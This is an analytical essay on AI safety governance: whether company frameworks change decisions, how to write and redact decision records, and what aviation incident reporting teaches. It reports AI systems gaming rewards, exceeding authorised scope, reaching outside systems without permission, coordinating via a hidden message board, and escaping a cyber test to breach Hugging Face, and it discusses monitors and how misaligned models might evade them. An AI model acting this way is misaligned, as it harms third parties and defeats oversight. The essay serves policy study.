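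Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). The table omits Gemini 3.5 Pro because shelving a model is not by itself evidence that Google DeepMind's framework influenced the decision.

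| Case | Trigger | Change in the work | Duration | Did the company credit its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compliance review, 2024 | Four missed requirements | Began tracking gaps in test techniques and changed or clarified three rules | Lasting | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards | Discarded recent training and changed the tasks | Three days of training | No |
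| Anthropic, April 2026 | Faulty tasks and accidental training on written reasoning | Froze changes and rebuilt the system | About a month | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Security staff saw risks growing faster than defences | Moved about 150 product engineers and stopped most new features | Until early summer for most teams | No |
| Anthropic, roadmap, May 2026 | Broader security work needed the resources | Postponed the secure-environment prototype | Four and a half months | Yes, through the roadmap |
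| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Models entered real systems during tests | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold on August 31 | No |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Paused internal work that lacked stronger controls | Unclear | Yes, by citing the Critical level |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused training aimed at deployment and held its largest run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | Unclear |
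| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents reached outside systems without permission | Paused training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Shelved the October release | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Meta, Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Delayed the launch | Unclear | Unclear |

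Most of the dramatic changes followed an incident or a fault that staff found during training. Companies most clearly credit their frameworks for smaller decisions, with the ASL-3 protections and the pause on Astra as the main exceptions. Frameworks may have little influence over large decisions, or companies may explain those decisions to the press by citing events that readers have heard of.

### Would the change have happened anyway?

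Crediting a framework with a change requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Several tests can still make an explanation of the change more or less believable.

One test is whether the rule existed before the disagreement it supposedly settled. Anthropic's policy already required stronger protection against misuse when researchers were developing the classifiers, so it could have influenced their work. OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards against a Critical capability during development was in force by December 2025, well before OpenAI paused work on Astra. But Anthropic amended its rule on insiders in the same month it activated the protections, so the final wording cannot explain the earlier security work.

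It also matters whether someone cited the rule before the decision. Karnofsky's colleagues did this when they pointed out that they would have to explain a change in the next report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, or use an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns, both listed on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). In February 2026, the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A dated message through any of these channels would be better evidence than an executive's later recollection.

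The message would have to name the rule, because Anthropic has had two frameworks since December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, covers cyberattacks, while the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. If staff cited a framework when they paused the cyber evaluations, it may have been the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Another test is whether something other than the framework is enough to explain the change. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the model if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action and alerts a person. The companies have different frameworks but built similar protections after similar incidents, so the incidents probably explain most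 of this work.

Anthropic's July review of its test transcripts had an even clearer outside cause, since Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted it. A follow-up letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office notes that Anthropic began the review two days after that disclosure, and that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. OpenAI's account of its failure led Anthropic to find its own, which is good evidence that disclosure is valuable but poor evidence that Anthropic's framework influenced the review.

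The April reassignment is harder to explain. That month, Anthropic concluded in a risk report on Mythos Preview, written under version 3 of its policy, that it would need to reduce risks faster. In another version of the report, Anthropic admitted to errors and called its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable future models. The policy may therefore have contributed by requiring staff to assess the model and write down what they found. But in its August post, Anthropic credits the security team, which had noticed that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that staff were using far more autonomous agents. The security team may have acted on these concerns before anyone drafted the report.

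A change that loses sales and brings little immediate benefit is more likely to have been made because of a rule, although concern for safety could lead to the same change without one. For example, a company has fewer reasons to keep a classifier that annoys paying customers than to pause tests after an embarrassing break-in.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi doubts that the exact rules matter much. He expects Anthropic and its rivals to work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but has not crossed one. If he is right, decisions depend mostly on executives' overall judgement of the danger and little on the framework's wording.

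It can be hard to tell whether a framework changed a decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. thezvi suggests that the model may be too specialised for general use, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors. Any of these reasons would lead to the same decision, but only the danger has much to do with the framework.

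On these tests, the classifiers are the best-supported case, followed by OpenAI's pause on Astra. The rule predated the classifiers, staff cited it, and commercial incentives weighed against them. OpenAI also applied an existing rule to Astra, but this was weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when it might have tightened its controls anyway. In both cases, the framework may have affected the size or timing of the work more than whether it happened. Karnofsky claims only that Anthropic would have achieved less without its framework.

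### What to write down, and when

A company can make these questions easier to answer by having staff write a short decision record before they know the outcome. The record should separate the event that raised the problem from the rule that determined the response, because an incident can prompt a review while a framework sets who may stop the work and what must happen before it resumes. It should also include the team's original plan, the options it rejected and what its members expected to do without the rule.

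In the invented case below, a developer plans to launch a new model with a cheaper classifier for blocking dangerous requests. Day 0 in the record is the planned launch date.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Launch on day 0 with the cheaper classifier. The product lead approved this plan 30 days earlier. |
| Trigger | On day −3, the cheaper classifier missed 60 of 1,000 dangerous test requests (6%). The current classifier missed 20 (2%). |
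| Rule | A replacement safeguard must work at least as well as the one it replaces. The rule took effect seven months earlier. |
| Who cited it | A safeguards engineer, in a message to the launch team on day −2. |
| Options | Launch and repair later; launch with the current classifier, at a serving cost 6% above plan; delay and improve the cheaper classifier. |
| Disagreement | The product lead expected little misuse and preferred to launch and repair later. |
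| Decision | On day −1, the executive responsible for the framework chose to delay. |
| Change in the work | Four engineers left a product feature and added a second check for requests that the cheaper classifier found uncertain. |
| Where it applies | All customer products, partner platforms and contractor accounts. An engineer tested each one. |
| Result | On day 11, the improved system missed 20 of 1,000 new test requests (2%). The company launched on day 12. |
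| Cost | A 12-day delay, four engineers for those 12 days, and a serving cost 1.5% above plan. |
| Without the rule | On day −1, the product lead wrote that the team would have launched on day 0 and repaired the classifier by day 30. |
| Other pressures | No customer, regulator or recent incident had raised the problem. |

The case passes most of the tests. The rule came before the disagreement, an engineer cited it, the team had a different plan, and the company accepted a delay to make the change. Based on the product lead's estimate, customers would otherwise have spent up to 30 days using a system that missed 6% of the test requests. Because of the rule, they waited 12 days for one that missed 2%.

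Listing the options prevents the company from overstating the framework's effect. The rule prohibited a launch with the weaker classifier, but the company could have launched on time with the current one at a higher cost. It waited 12 days partly to save money. If it said only that its framework had delayed the launch, it would take credit for a partly commercial choice.

The number of test requests matters too. If the developer had tried only 100, the comparison would have been between about six missed requests and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The engineers also needed new requests for the final test, because they could have adjusted the system to catch the ones it had missed before.

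A team that wanted to look responsible could still abuse this record by proposing a reckless plan so that the framework would appear to correct it. The original plan therefore needs a date from before anyone raised the rule. The company also needs brief entries for cases in which someone cited a rule and nothing changed, or in which an executive overruled the objection. Without them, it could not say how often the framework failed to affect a decision.

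Karnofsky's concern about pressure on assessments suggests that someone who is not responsible for the launch should record the test results before the team discusses how they would affect the schedule. The record should also include disagreements. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides about whether to raise the company's estimate of misalignment risk in August. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic published a review of its report by one of its models, which had access to internal documents.

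The form should stay short. Karnofsky warns that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable may follow its letter and neglect its purpose, and a long form for every small decision would encourage that. A company could require a full record only when a rule changes a schedule, a design, a team's work or who has access to a model. When someone cites a rule that changes none of these, it could ask for a line or two.

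## Sorting details that can be published from details that cannot

Decision records that staff write for colleagues often include facts that the company should not publish. The usual name for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar who knows when a family will be out is more likely to succeed.

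Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of hazardous information. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is dangerous even without such detail, because a capable person can work out the rest, sometimes just from learning that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an adversary benefits from learning which ones worry experts. A company therefore cannot assume that a fact is safe to repeat just because others have published it.

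Bostrom lists these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

### Six kinds of detail that can do harm

Dangerous technical knowledge does the most direct harm, because someone can use it to make a weapon. A writer explaining a delayed launch could reveal such knowledge by, for example, quoting the biology question that a model answered too well. Readers need to know which threshold was in doubt, but they can judge the delay without seeing the question or the answer.

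A published description of a weakness in a safeguard saves attackers the work of finding it. The description can help them even after the weakness is repaired, since other developers' systems may share it.

Security details are also hard to sort, because the same figure can reassure customers and help an intruder. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, warns that details of security infrastructure can reveal both what a defender can do and where it is vulnerable. Customers can see from OpenAI's 30-minute limit for alerting its staff to worrying activity that the company responds quickly, but an intruder can use the same limit to estimate how long there is before anyone looks.

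Rivals can copy training methods. This harms the company, and it may harm everyone if a method makes models more capable before developers know how to make them safe. If a method only makes models safer, the public gains when rivals copy it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how to discuss training without revealing much of it. To support its claim that its training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, extensive information about each type of task and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 100. It published the scoring instructions and the highest score, 18, but not the tasks. It also admitted that the scoring had failed to run on a small minority of them. Outsiders can criticise the method, but they have to trust Anthropic and its model on the scores.

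Publishing personal data can expose staff to retaliation and customers to embarrassment, and it can make later records less honest. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. It found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts, and the quality of debate also seemed to fall. Similarly, a product lead who expects their objections to be published may stop writing them down.

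The last kind of detail is information a future model could learn from. Developers train models on public text, so a published description of a monitoring system may end up in a later model's training data. Charnock and colleagues warn that misaligned models could use such information to evade safeguards. Published test questions also stop being useful if a model learns the answers in training. Withholding these details from the public only partly solves the problem, because companies also let models read internal documents, as Anthropic did when one of its models reviewed the August risk report. A company that wants to hide its monitoring from its own models has to restrict the details internally too.

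### When it helps to keep a design secret

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that depend on keeping their design secret. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including one that the enemy should be able to steal the cipher without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs's principle, as engineers now call it, is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. This matters because an army can replace a leaked key quickly, but a single leak of a secret design may force it to replace every machine.

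Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, make a mathematical case for openness. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine for flaws. Some are attackers, while others are researchers who report what they find. Attackers usually gain more from a flaw, and a closed system costs more to examine than an open one. If *n* hackers examine the same system, the probability that hacker *i* finds the flaw first is

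*w*(*s*ᵢ) / [*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)],

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill.

In a simplified example, one attacker and one researcher are equally skilled, and each knows what the other wants. Finding a flaw is worth 100 to the attacker and 20 to the researcher, and examining the closed system costs 15.

1. If both examine the open system, each finds the flaw first half the time. The attacker expects to gain 50 and the researcher 10.
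2. The attacker does better by moving to the closed system alone, for a gain of 100 − 15 = 85.
3. The researcher now expects 20 from the open system. Following the attacker would bring 10 − 15 = −5, so the researcher stays.

The attacker finds the flaw in the closed system, while the researcher finds the flaw in the open system and reports it. Park and Park prove that this holds for many systems if enough hackers take part.

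Their model covers who finds a flaw first but not what happens afterwards. Openness helps less if nobody can repair the flaw quickly, and Park and Park acknowledge that developers are struggling to keep up with the flaws AI tools now find. Openness about a design is also different from publishing a particular flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further and raised the risk of a first attack.

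In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tries to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Programmers who publish code hope that many outsiders will improve it, and they have no other way to reach everyone who uses it. An army can order its own units to fix a weakness, so it gains little by making the weakness public. Secrecy also works best against an attacker's first attempt, and works poorly if attackers can easily try again and learn each time. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire described his paper as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises.

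The assumption holds fairly well for the general design of a classifier on a public AI product. Anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones the system refuses, so a company gains little by hiding that the classifier exists or that it works in two stages.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a poor guide to whether to publish the classifier's exact settings, training examples and known errors. Like a key, they are valuable to an attacker, but they are harder to replace because retraining takes time and the new version may repeat many of the old mistakes.

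Secrecy also helps with covert monitoring. An attacker learns something each time a classifier refuses a request, but learns much less from a monitor that silently records suspicious activity. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model includes a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and that he thought secrecy helped greatly with surveillance. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to dangerous biological knowledge, because that knowledge isn't a system that its owner can redesign to stay secure after disclosure.

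A company can also get expert criticism without publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also say that British and American government testers found weaknesses in non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards, and so got the main benefit of openness while showing the classifiers to only a few people.

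### How harmless facts combine

A detail that is safe to publish alone can be harmful when combined with another. Bostrom points out that someone designing a biological weapon would draw on research in virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, most of which scientists publish for good reasons.

The invented launch from the previous section, in which a developer waited 12 days to improve a cheaper classifier, can show how this happens. Suppose that the developer and its staff reveal three facts in different places:

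- In its account of the delay, the company writes that the current classifier would have raised serving costs 6% above plan, and that the improved system raised them 1.5%.
- In a research paper, its engineers write that the cheaper classifier accounts for 1% of the planned serving cost.
- In a conference talk, an engineer explains that the improved system runs the cheaper classifier on every request and sends uncertain ones to the current classifier for a second check.

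Replacing the cheaper classifier with the current one would add 6% to a plan that already includes 1% for classification, so running the current classifier on every request would cost 7% of the planned serving cost. Using it as the second check costs only 1.5%, so the company must be sending it about 21% of requests (1.5 ÷ 7), if requests cost roughly the same to check.

A reader can now work out that nearly four in five requests never reach the stronger classifier, even though nobody disclosed that figure. It shows an attacker how selective the second check is and gives a rival a setting that the engineers may have spent days finding. The company can prevent this by writing only that the improved system cost less to run than the current classifier would have. Readers still learn that the company accepted an extra cost, but they can't calculate the share of requests that reach the stronger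 classifier.

Someone has to compare a draft with the company's earlier papers, talks and reports before publication. The check should cover details about people as well as systems. "A safeguards engineer" may be anonymous in a large company, but adding the date of a meeting could leave only one person who fits the description.

### What Charnock and colleagues would disclose

Charnock and colleagues weigh information in this way for models that developers use for their own "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes their research, development or infrastructure. Examples include writing code to train a new model and running its safety tests. The researchers sort the information into four categories.

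| Category | What a developer would disclose | Benefit | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, how internal models relate to public ones, and how much computing power they use | Outsiders can follow the pace of internal progress | Rivals learn about strategy or speed up their own automation | Summaries, short delays and private reports |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how serious an internal accident could be | Rivals learn workflows, and weak oversight attracts criticism | General descriptions for the public and specifics for trusted third parties |
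| Safety mitigations | Protections, attempts to defeat them, and results of misalignment tests | Outsiders gain assurance, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the protections | General or redacted public accounts, with secure transfer of the rest to third parties |
| Governance | Banned uses, access rules, reporting channels and planned responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can judge accountability and insider risk | Companies face embarrassment, avoid examining themselves, or excuse weak practices by pointing to weaker rivals | Public summaries and confidential reviews |

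A company that will not disclose everything could start with four answers that would probably bring large benefits at little risk. It would describe the worrying behaviour it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, and what protections are in place. It would also give the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

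They conclude that companies can mitigate most of the risks. Their best support is the distinction between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing an alignment practice generally reveals no specific vulnerability, whereas describing a classifier or monitor might, so companies have good reason to publish more about their alignment practices.

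Their other evidence is mostly precedent. OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents, and Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company. These examples are evidence that companies can publish such information, but not that publishing it did no harm. The companies presumably chose details they already considered safe.

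The main remedy is to give sensitive details to a smaller audience. This protects the information fairly well, but the public loses some of the benefit of disclosure. A regulator with the full document can judge whether a monitor works, while a member of the public who reads only that the company monitors its agents cannot. This tradeoff affects one of the four priority answers, the description of the protections in place, which could be harmless or dangerous depending on how specific it is.

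Some risks remain even in a summary. Charnock and colleagues offer no specific way to stop companies from using a rival's weak governance to excuse their own. They also admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, though they think companies have little incentive to mislead because their statements leave a written record. That record deters misleading statements only if someone later obtains evidence to check them against.

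Their claim is therefore convincing for alignment practices and most governance rules, where a general description is useful and fairly safe. It is weaker for safeguards, where the remedies limit the risk mainly by making the public rely on someone else's judgement.

### A rule for sorting details

Swire's question about defenders needs to change for an account of a decision, because most readers will not repair a classifier. They want to judge whether the framework changed the company's work. A company should publish each detail in the most precise form that helps readers make that judgement more than it raises the risk of harm. Staff can apply this rule in four steps.

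1. **Name the question that the detail answers.** It might show whether the rule existed before the disagreement, or what the company gave up. If it answers no useful question, leave it out unless it is plainly harmless.
2. **Estimate the extra harm.** Ask what someone could do with the detail that they could not do with public information, including facts that they could combine with it.
3. **Try a less precise version.** Replace a name with a role or an exact figure with a range. Publish that version if it still answers the question and removes most of the harm.
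4. **Compare what remains.** If the harm would be limited, publish when the detail is worth more to readers. If the detail could help someone cause mass casualties, keep it from the public however informative it is, and show it to an outside reviewer who can handle it safely.

The last step is deliberately cautious because a company can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back a published one. Staff should not apply the same caution to ordinary commercial details, or they would withhold nearly everything.

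Publishing a detail does less extra harm if it is already public, but how much less depends on how hard it is to find. Publishing a figure adds little risk if anyone with an account could measure it in an hour. But a company that gathers and publishes facts scattered across 50 technical papers saves an attacker much of the work.

*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates security motives for secrecy from competitive ones, and a company should do the same. An expected loss of sales is a cost to the company, but the record should not describe it as a danger to the public. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its report on Opus 4.6, where it reveals commercial details when the public benefit justifies it. Embarrassment should not count as harm at all, although a misleading detail may need an explanation.

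Insiders can be poor judges of what needs to stay secret. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as dangerous. A company can guard against this by asking whoever wants to withhold a detail to explain in one sentence who could misuse it and how. Someone outside the launch team should then decide whether the explanation is believable.

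### Applying the rule to the invented launch

The table shows how the rule applies to each field of the decision record for the cheaper classifier, assuming the company publishes after the launch, when the engineers have finished their repairs.

| Field | What it adds for a reader | Possible harm | Version to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | The team had intended to do something else | Little after the launch | The plan and its approval date |
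| Trigger | The problem was real | Exact miss rates help attackers judge the system | The cheaper classifier missed three times as many of 1,000 test requests as the current one |
| Rule | The rule came before the disagreement | None, because the framework is public | The wording and the date it took effect |
| Who cited it | The rule came up before the decision | Colleagues could identify the engineer | The date and "a member of staff" |
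| Options | The company could have launched on time | Exact costs help rivals | All three options, without exact costs |
| Disagreement | The rule met resistance | Staff may become less candid | The argument, without the product lead's role |
| Decision | Someone with authority chose to delay | Little, because the executive's role is public | The date, role and choice |
| Change in the work | Engineers built something because of the rule | Exact settings help attackers and rivals | Four engineers moved and added a second check, without its settings |
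| Where it applies | The protection covers every system | A list of gaps would direct attackers to them | The full list, because engineers tested every system |
| Result | The work succeeded | The miss rate describes a system still in use | The improved system matched the current classifier, with the exact rate open to dispute |
| Cost | The company gave something up | Exact serving costs reveal how the system works | The 12-day delay, the four engineers, and a smaller cost increase than the current classifier would have caused |
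| Without the rule | The team would probably have launched on time | Readers could identify the product lead | The dated prediction, from "a member of staff" |
| Other pressures | No other cause is obvious | None in this case | The whole entry |

Most of the evidence that the rule mattered can be published, including the dates, the original plan, the rejected options and the prediction. Most of the sensitive details concern how well the classifier works. A real case would be harder if the weakness had not been fixed or the account involved a customer.

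The versions also must not reveal sensitive information when combined. If the company wrote that the cheaper classifier missed 6% of requests, and elsewhere that this was three times the current rate, readers could work out that the current classifier misses 2%. Because the improved system matched that rate, they would also know the miss rate of the system in use.

Reasonable people would disagree about whether to publish the 2% figure. Without it, readers know only that the new system matched the old one, which may have been poor. They also cannot rule out that the threefold difference was due to chance. Supporters of publishing could add that determined attackers will estimate the rate anyway by sending requests.

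An opponent could reply that this is hard for attackers, because the company may close their accounts while they experiment. The figure would also help them compare developers and choose the weakest. Staff who know that the company will publish the figure may also be tempted to choose easier test requests, much as publishing transcripts seems to have discouraged dissent at the Federal Reserve.

The decision should depend on what the classifier protects against. If it blocks requests for help with minor fraud, the company should publish the exact result, because customers can use it and the extra harm is small. If it blocks requests for help with biological weapons, it would be better to publish only that the classifier missed fewer than 5% of test requests and show the exact figure to an outside reviewer. But if the miss rate rose from 2% to 4% in the next version, the company could truthfully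 publish the same statement, and the public would not know that the rate had doubled.

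## How aviation publishes incidents while protecting reporters, and how AI companies compare

Aviation has been trying to get people to report their mistakes for much longer than AI companies have. A pilot who admits a mistake can lose the right to fly, but if the pilot keeps quiet, other crews may repeat it. The United States tries to solve this with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which publishes accounts of errors and hazards without naming the people who report them.

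The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

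### How a pilot's report becomes public

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for ASRS but does not run it. The FAA recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no such power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA began operating the system in April 1976.

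Anyone can file a report. Of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, and 1,302 from flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent between 233 and 266 each. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
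2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They refer crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and alert an organisation that can act on it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy.
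5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, combine reports about the same event, and add selected cases to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

Once NASA no longer holds a reporter's name, nobody can obtain it from the agency. However, researchers then cannot ask the reporter new questions or check the account against the original report.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It also waives fines and suspensions for someone who inadvertently breaks a flying rule and reports it within 10 days of the event or of when they should have known about it. The waiver does not apply if the violation involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found the person in violation during the previous five years.

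The protection is narrower than full immunity. If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and a controller notices, the FAA can still investigate using the controller's information and find that the pilot broke the rules, but a pilot who filed a report in time avoids the penalty. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and says it now generally receives over 10,000 a month, though February was lower. The public sees only some of them. InvestigateWest reported in an undated and probably old article that staff fully processed and posted about 20%, and quoted the system's director as saying its funding had been flat since 1997.

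Published reports sometimes include what changed as a result. After NASA passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, it published a representative's reply, which said that the markings met the standard but that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. This is a small example of process disclosure, since readers learn about the problem and the change the airport planned even though the standard didn't require it.

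The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a separate program in which employees report to their companies. Submissions fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the review suggests better safety, seasonal effects and weaker participation as possible reasons. A count of decisions that an AI framework changed would be just as ambiguous, because it could fall if engineers had learned to follow the rules from the start or if nobody cited them any more.

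### Airline data and cockpit recordings

Airlines also have flight data and internal reports that could embarrass them. Federal law lets the FAA withhold safety information that a company submits voluntarily if the information helps the agency do its work and disclosure would discourage such submissions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has a similar protection. In an older text of the law hosted by ProPublica, the NTSB protection applies only if the Board finds that disclosure would inhibit people from volunteering that type of information.

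This protection gives regulators details that they might not otherwise get, but it keeps many of those details from the public. It is easiest to defend for information that a company has no duty to provide. Anyone who reports an incident to NASA under the FAA's program, including an airline, must still file any reports that other rules require.

The rules for cockpit recordings offer another way to separate public from private information. Under govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB may not release the audio, but it must publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Readers can learn what the crew knew and decided without hearing people's last moments. Another part of the code on govinfo lets a court allow a party to a lawsuit to obtain the recording if the published transcript and other evidence are not enough for a fair trial.

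The same rule could work for an AI company's decisions. An investigator could publish the sentence in which an engineer objected to a launch and leave out the rest of the meeting. But an AI company publishing its own account chooses the relevant passages, whereas the NTSB makes that choice in aviation.

In 2026, the NTSB discovered that people could recreate audio from images of sound frequencies in cockpit recordings, which it had included in its public files for years. The agency acknowledged in *Docket Status* that people had used such images to reconstruct approximate audio, including from the crash of UPS Flight 2976 in Louisville. A spokesperson told KRDO that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture". The agency temporarily closed its public files on every investigation, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

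One person who reconstructed the audio told the broadcaster that someone could have written the code without AI, but that it would have taken much longer. A company deciding what to publish therefore has to consider what readers will be able to extract from a chart or image with better tools later. It also needs a way to withdraw one kind of file without closing the whole archive.

### What the reports had not shown about the 737 MAX

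None of these arrangements exposed the engineering decisions behind the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

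Investigations revealed the reasons. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its final report in September 2020 described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

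The committee also found that Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Federal prosecutors, who can compel a company to hand over documents, conducted a criminal investigation at the same time. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

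American pilots did send ASRS reports about the MAX. In November 2018, after the first crash, some reported that the nose had dropped unexpectedly or that the manual was inadequate. But before that crash, most pilots did not know MCAS existed, so they could hardly have reported a concern about its design. They could describe what an aircraft did, but not which test result an engineer had left out of a submission or what a sales contract had promised.

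A Boeing engineer could have written to NASA, since its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from anyone. But the system's waiver of penalties protects people who break flying rules, so it offers little to an engineer who has broken none and fears their employer's reaction. An AI reporting system modeled on ASRS would probably have the same weakness. It might collect many reports of models misbehaving but few of executives rejecting a safer design.

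### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face breach

The closest AI equivalent to a published accident investigation concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and published a 37-page technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

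OpenAI revealed several internal decisions that it could have left out.

| Date in 2026 | What staff had found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The chronology mentions no intervention |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to unexpected activity in a cybersecurity test, including use of a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
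| July 5–6 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted the agents' access |
| July 7 | Leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the significance of agents communicating with each other | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
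| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| July 25 | One internal research model had driven most of the activity | Stopped all training and use of that model |

The June 27 entry is the most informative because it shows that a monitoring tool worked, people investigated, and they allowed the test to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this period as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Without the June 27 entry, readers might have concluded that OpenAI only needed better alerts, when it also needed a better way to decide what an alert meant.

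But the chronology omits the reason for the advice to continue, the rule that staff applied, and who approved the restart on July 7. The responders may have thought that the agents were safely contained, or they may not have wanted to lose an expensive run. These explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that those powers had been unclear. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

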